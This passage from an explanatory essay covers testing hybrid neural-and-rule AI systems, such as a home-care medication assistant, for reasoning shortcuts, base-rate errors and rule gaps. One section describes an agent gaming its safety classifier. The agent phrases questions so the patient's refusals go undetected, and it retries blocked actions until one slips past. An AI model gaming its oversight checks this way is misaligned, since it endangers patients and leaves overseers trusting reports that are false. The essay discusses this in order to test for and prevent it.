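A classifier's warnings can be wrong much more often when unacceptable actions are rare. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut built a governor for a robot arm that uses such a classifier. In their validation data, 46% of the actions were unacceptable, and 866 of the classifier's 1,190 warnings (73%) were right. If only 1% of a robot's tasks were unacceptable and the error rates stayed the same, about 3% of the classifier's warnings would be right.

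Raising specificity increases the share of correct alarms far more than raising sensitivity does. In the refusal example, raising sensitivity from 95% to 99% leaves 17% of alarms correct, while raising specificity to 99% makes 49% of them correct. A second check helps even more. If an independent check with the same error rates as the original examines the 590 alarms, about 90 true alarms and 25 false ones remain, so 78% are correct, but the system now misses about 10 dangerous refusals instead of 5. The second check also needs its own source of facts, such as the pharmacy record.

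### Right verdicts on wrong grounds

In 1993, the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon trained neural networks on an invented welfare benefit that covers the cost of visiting a husband or wife in hospital. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, describe his experiment and repeat it with modern methods. An applicant must meet six conditions:

- be of pension age, which is 60 for women and 65 for men
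- have paid at least four of the last five contributions
- be married to the patient
- not be absent from the United Kingdom
- have no more than £3,000 in capital
- live less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is staying there, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient

Bench-Capon's networks were given cases that each contained 12 relevant details and 52 irrelevant ones. The networks were over 98% accurate but had not properly learned the conditions about age and distance.

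The networks could do without these two conditions because the ineligible applicants in the data failed about four conditions each. A network that checks any of the others will usually detect a failure and reject them. Four of the six conditions are enough to classify 98.95% of the cases correctly.

Steging and colleagues exposed the gap with specially built test sets. In one, every applicant meets all the conditions except possibly the one about age, so only age and sex can decide the case. Another does the same for distance. They also made "one-failure" data, in which every ineligible applicant fails exactly one condition. Networks with one hidden layer gave these percentages of correct answers:

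| Training data | Ordinary test | One-failure test | Age test | Distance test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,400 ordinary cases | 99.0 | 72.4 | 52.1 | 50.1 |
| 50,000 ordinary cases | 99.8 | 81.0 | 60.2 | 64.4 |
| 2,400 one-failure cases | 96.1 | 90.5 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| 50,000 one-failure cases | 99.6 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 |

The network in the first row is 99% accurate but does no better than chance on distance. It scores 52% on the age test, below the 57.5% it would get by rejecting everyone. Training on twenty times as much ordinary data helped only a little, while training on 2,400 well-chosen cases gave much better results on both conditions than training on 50,000 ordinary ones. But retraining doesn't always put the boundary in the right place. After Bench-Capon retrained his networks on one-failure cases, they treated women as pensioners from 45 and men from 50.

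The problem also appears with real law. Steging and colleagues encoded the Dutch rules on when someone must pay for damage, which give 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on 500 examples, covering about 35% of those cases, scored 98–99% on an ordinary test. But the networks usually ignored it when the harm couldn't be attributed to the person, which should have been enough to reject the claim. Steging and colleagues put the error rate at 87.5%, but the 91–94% accuracy they report on the same test set implies a rate closer to half or three-quarters, which is still far too high.

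The method has three steps: checking that the network is accurate overall, using expert knowledge to build a test set for each condition, and comparing the network's answers with the correct ones on each set. Its weakness is that someone has to know the conditions already. Nobody has a formula for "serious harm", but nurses can name things that contribute to it. The designer of the home-care assistant could collect one set of refusals in which the only worry is that the medicine prevents blood clots, and another in which the only worry is that this is the third missed day. If the network gives low estimates for either set, it has missed something that nurses consider important.

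### How reasoning shortcuts arise

Separating facts from rules should prevent a system from reaching right verdicts on wrong grounds, and it largely does when people have labelled the facts. But labelling takes a lot of work. A hospital, for example, has records of when nurses intervened but not of whether each patient was confused at the time. The designer may therefore train the network through the rules. The network estimates the facts, the rules turn those estimates into a decision, and training adjusts the network until the decisions match the records.

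A network trained this way can learn a *reasoning shortcut*, meaning that it gets the final answers right while misreading the facts on which the rules depend. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, use the example of a car with one rule: stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. The training data contain only images and the decision to stop or go. Suppose the network has swapped the two facts:

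| On the road | What the network reports | Decision | Correct? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Nothing | Go | Yes |
| A red light | A pedestrian | Stop | Yes |
| A pedestrian | A red light | Stop | Yes |
| Both | Both | Stop | Yes |

Every answer is right, so training has no reason to correct the swap. In the common probabilistic method, the probability of a decision is the sum of the probabilities of all the combinations of facts that lead to it:

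*P*(stop) = *P*(red light only) + *P*(pedestrian only) + *P*(both)

Training rewards a high total regardless of how the network divides it among the three terms. More images of the same kind therefore can't help, even if they include every possible combination.

The swap becomes dangerous when the company reuses the network in an ambulance and adds a rule that in an emergency the vehicle may pass a red light but must still stop for pedestrians. The network reports a pedestrian as a red light, so the ambulance doesn't stop. Both the old and new rules are correct, so a designer who tests only the edited rule would miss the network's error.

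The home-care assistant could fail in the same way. Suppose its rule is to call the nurse if the patient has fallen or is confused, and the training data show only whether a nurse was called. The network could mistake falls for confusion and confusion for falls, and still get every call right. If someone later adds a rule to send an ambulance after a fall, the assistant will send ambulances to confused patients instead of those who have fallen.

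### How many shortcuts there are

Marconato and colleagues also show how to count the shortcuts. Let *g* be the true facts in a case, *α(g)* the facts that the network reports, and *β* the function that applies the rules. A way of reading the facts, *α*, fits the training data if

*β*(*α*(*g*)) = *β*(*g*) for every combination *g* in the data.

Every *α* that satisfies this, except the correct one, is a shortcut. In the car example, the network must label an empty road as empty, because no other label leads to "go". It can give each of the other three situations any of the three remaining labels. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 readings, of which 26 are shortcuts.

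Now suppose the training data also show what the vehicle should do in emergencies, and the network recognises emergencies correctly. A red light alone means "stop" normally and "go" in an emergency, so only the correct report fits the data. For a pedestrian alone, either "pedestrian" or "both" fits, and the same is true when both are present. This leaves four readings, all of which detect every pedestrian. The three shortcuts among them can be wrong only about whether there is also a red light. This is a good reason to train on several tasks that use the same facts in different ways.

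The 2023 experiments show that networks learn shortcuts in practice. In one task, a network received the correct values of three yes-or-no facts and had to pass them to a rule that checked whether an odd number were true. It saw every possible combination. Marconato and colleagues trained 30 nearly perfect networks with each of three methods for connecting networks to rules, and all 90 learned a shortcut.

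In another task, the network had to add two handwritten digits but trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, so it could swap even digits for odd ones and still get the sums right. One method had an F1 score of 99.3% on the sums and 0.2% on the digits. With real driving images, a system that had to identify 21 facts and choose among four actions had an F1 score of 71.4% on the actions but only 39.4% on the facts. Training it with labels for the facts raised the fact score to 60.5% and lowered the action score to 68.2%. A designer who looked only at the action scores would therefore have chosen the version that identified the facts less accurately.

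### Detecting a shortcut

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview by the same research group (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), describes tests that a designer can run before and after training. A program called countrss estimates how many shortcuts a set of rules and training cases allows, so the designer can find an ambiguous task before training anything. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats the question as a logical puzzle, with a procedure that checks whether the rules leave only one possible reading of the facts. This determines whether any shortcut exists, but not how many.

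The same paper proves that ruling out swaps is not enough. Suppose a network learns to recognise the hand signs in rock-paper-scissors only from who won. If it swaps rock and paper, it will name the wrong winner whenever those two meet. But if it reports rock as paper, paper as scissors and scissors as rock, it will get every result right. A designer who checks only for pairs of confused facts would miss this cycle.

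The most reliable test after training is to compare the facts the network reports with labels from people. When there are few labels, the designer can train several networks on the same task and compare their reports. If the task allows no shortcuts, networks that all fit the data perfectly must agree about the facts. So if such networks disagree about pedestrians, for example, the task allows shortcuts, which accuracy alone wouldn't reveal. Agreement doesn't rule out a shortcut, since all the networks may have learned the same one.

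A method called bears builds on this idea by training 5 to 10 networks, encouraging them to differ, and averaging their outputs. Confidence then drops for red lights and pedestrians, which the networks confuse in different ways, and stays high for green lights. Ordinary systems of this kind tend to be very confident about facts they have learned wrongly, so an assistant that refers only low-confidence cases to a nurse would never refer a case involving a swapped fact. A newer method, NeSyDM, gets similar or better results from a single, more complex network.

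### Removing it

Labelling the facts is the most direct remedy, although in the worst case people would have to label every combination of facts. The disagreements among networks can show which cases to label first, and Marconato and colleagues report that this works better than choosing cases by one network's uncertainty. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes a method that needs fewer labels, in which the network classifies new cases by their similarity to a few labelled examples of each fact. The paper reports very good results on difficult benchmarks, but its guarantee assumes that examples of the same fact form a distinct cluster. Pictures of pedestrians may do so, but examples of confusion may not, because one confused patient can be silent while another talks constantly.

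Other remedies change what the network can learn:

- **Another rule.** Stating that a light can't be red and green at once makes it harder to pass off pedestrians as red lights, provided that the training images include pedestrians at green lights.
- **Another task.** Training on both the sum and the product of two digits can leave only the correct reading in cases where the sum alone does not. The choice of task matters, because asking which digit is larger can leave a shortcut in place.
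- **Separate processing.** If the network processes each object separately, it can't exchange facts between them. This eliminated the shortcuts in the task with three yes-or-no facts, but not in the task with 16 pairs of digits. It is also hard to apply to a conversation, where one sentence may be evidence of both confusion and danger.
- **A different connection.** Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, encode rules and constraints together in one matrix, and find that how a designer connects the logic to the network strongly affects whether shortcuts arise.

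Renaming the facts after training works only if the network has consistently swapped their labels. An engineer can switch the names if the network labels falls as confusion and confusion as falls, but this would not help if it labels both as confusion, because the labels then no longer distinguish the two.

Marconato and colleagues conclude that no remedy suits every task and that no effective remedy yet avoids substantial labelling costs. For the home-care assistant, I would pay nurses to label the facts in a few hundred varied conversations. A language model could label more, and it is unlikely to swap "fallen" and "confused" outright, because it has learned these words from ordinary text. But it can get even basic facts wrong, so nurses should check a sample of its labels.

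### Cases that the rules can't describe

A hybrid can identify every fact on its list correctly and still fail because the important fact isn't on the list, as with the imaginary AI therapist that ignored a threat of self-harm. Jahn and colleagues rely on an advisor to supply the missing rule, but they mention in a footnote that the advisor usually can't observe the whole situation and may not receive the same information as the agent. If the advisor reads only a log of extracted facts, the missing fact won't be there either, so the advisor needs to see some original conversations.

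Ordinary testing also tends to miss rare gaps. If one refusal in 1,000 involves something the rules don't mention, a random sample of 500 refusals has a 61% chance of containing no such case. The designer would need to sample about 3,000 refusals for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

In a better test, the designer gives nurses a varied set of conversations, without the rules, and asks them to write down everything that would affect their decision. Anything in their notes but not in the rule base, such as a tablet that made the patient fall, is a candidate for a new rule. While the assistant is in use, a language model can answer the same open question about each conversation and refer possible gaps to a person. It will miss some gaps and raise false alarms, but it doesn't depend on the existing list of facts.

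### Explanations that stop at the facts

As the refused-dose example showed, the assistant's log can record which rule triggered an alert but not why the network put the risk at 0.6. A reasoning shortcut makes the explanation false as well as incomplete. The car with the swapped facts would report that it stopped for a red light when there was only a pedestrian. Shortcuts also undermine formal proofs. Even if an engineer proved that the car always stops when the fact "pedestrian" is true, the car could still run someone over if the network failed to mark that fact as true.

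Having the network cite its evidence is a partial remedy. The assistant could show the nurse the sentence that most affected its estimate, for example "I haven't had one since Sunday." The designer can test this explanation by deleting the sentence and running the case again. If the estimate stays at 0.6, the sentence wasn't necessary, and the explanation is misleading or at least incomplete. If the estimate falls to 0.1, the explanation is more credible. The test shows only that the sentence affected the estimate, so a nurse still has to judge whether it should have.

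### Agents that learn to satisfy the classifier

A classifier that works well on ordinary cases may fail once an agent learns from its outputs. Suppose the home-care assistant loses points in training whenever it fails to report a dangerous refusal, and a classifier decides whether the patient refused. The assistant could learn to ask, "Shall we leave it for later?" The patient says yes, the classifier finds no refusal, and the assistant avoids the penalty even though the patient still hasn't taken her medicine. The assistant has learned to keep her from refusing in words the classifier recognizes, so the rule no longer protects her.

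This can happen even if the agent doesn't learn. If a governor blocks a proposal and lets the agent try again, each attempt is another chance for a mistake. The classifier in the robot-arm governor missed about 33% of unacceptable actions. If an agent made three different unacceptable proposals and the errors were independent, at least one would get through 69% of the time.

There is little direct evidence about ethical hybrids. Jahn and colleagues name this kind of exploitation, known as *reward hacking*, as a weakness of purely learned approaches. They list "oversight hacking" among the things to test in their own architecture, but they have not yet reported doing so. Two reinforcement-learning examples suggest that the risk is real. A Pac-Man agent learned to exploit a loophole in its rules, and Dargasz had to design her rewards so that the robot wouldn't push people into the water in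 order to rescue them.

The designer can test for this failure by having nurses judge a random sample of the actions the classifier approved, early and late in training. If the classifier flags fewer violations over time but the nurses don't find fewer, the agent has learned to satisfy the classifier. The best precaution is to keep a second classifier that the agent never trains against and to limit how often the agent can retry a blocked action. The drawback is that an agent that can't learn from a classifier will keep proposing actions that the classifier blocks.

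### A test plan for the home-care assistant

The order of the tests matters, because a failure in one part can hide or imitate a failure in another.

**1. Testing the facts alone.** Nurses label refusal, competence and serious harm in conversations the network has not seen. The designer measures sensitivity and specificity for each fact and for each important group of patients, and adds cases in which a single detail decides the answer. If the network detects 95% of dangerous refusals overall but only 60% of those where the third missed day is the only warning sign, it has learned about dangerous drugs and neglected missed doses. Good results show that the network agrees with the nurses, so this test won't reveal a bias the nurses share.

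**2. The designer can test the rules alone by giving them correct facts.** Three yes-or-no facts have eight combinations, so the designer can check them all. Ten facts have 1,024, which a computer can still check easily, although people have to decide the right answers. Nurses who haven't read the rules should write the expected decisions. A mismatch shows that a rule is missing, is badly translated, or conflicts with another rule without a ranking between them, and more training data for the network won't fix it. For example, this test would reveal that the assistant has no instruction for when a confused patient refuses a harmless tablet.

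**3. Test the whole system.** The assistant now receives complete conversations, and the designer records both the facts it reports and what it does:

| Facts | Action | What it shows about the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | It handled this case properly |
| Right | Wrong | A rule is wrong, or the assistant failed to carry out the decision |
| Wrong | Wrong | The network's mistake reached the patient |
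| Wrong | Right | The mistake did no harm this time, but a new rule could make it dangerous |

An ordinary accuracy score counts the last row as a success, so the designer should report that row separately. If the first two tests went well and many cases fall in the second row, the fault is probably in the connection between the parts. For example, the assistant may have decided to alert the nurse and then sent a message that she couldn't understand.

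**4. Altering the cases.** The designer changes one detail at a time and checks whether the decision changes when it should. Replacing a heart medicine with a vitamin tablet should cancel the alert. Changing the patient's name should not affect the decision, and if it does, the network is using irrelevant information. The designer also adds a temporary rule that treats two facts differently, such as the ambulance rule for falls. If the assistant then sends ambulances to confused patients, its earlier good results depended on a shortcut.

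**5. Unfamiliar cases.** Testers could try a new drug, a patient who speaks a regional dialect, or a visitor who answers on the patient's behalf. The assistant doesn't have to solve every case, but it should recognise when it may be unable to handle one and ask someone. If it treats the visitor's "no thanks" as the patient's refusal with 99% confidence, low confidence can't be the only trigger for a referral.

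The designer also has to consider how much each test can prove. If the assistant misses none of 100 dangerous refusals, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%. If only 1% of refusals are dangerous, the designer would have to go through about 10,000 refusals to find 100 dangerous ones, and will probably need to collect them on purpose instead. Dangerous refusals will then be much more common in the sample than in real life, so the designer must recalculate the share of false alarms using the 1% rate before telling nurses what to expect.

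Changing either the network or the rules requires testing more than the part that changed. Retraining can make the network wrong about facts it used to get right, so the first test and the last three need repeating. Editing a rule means repeating the last four, because the new rule may depend on a distinction the network never had to learn.
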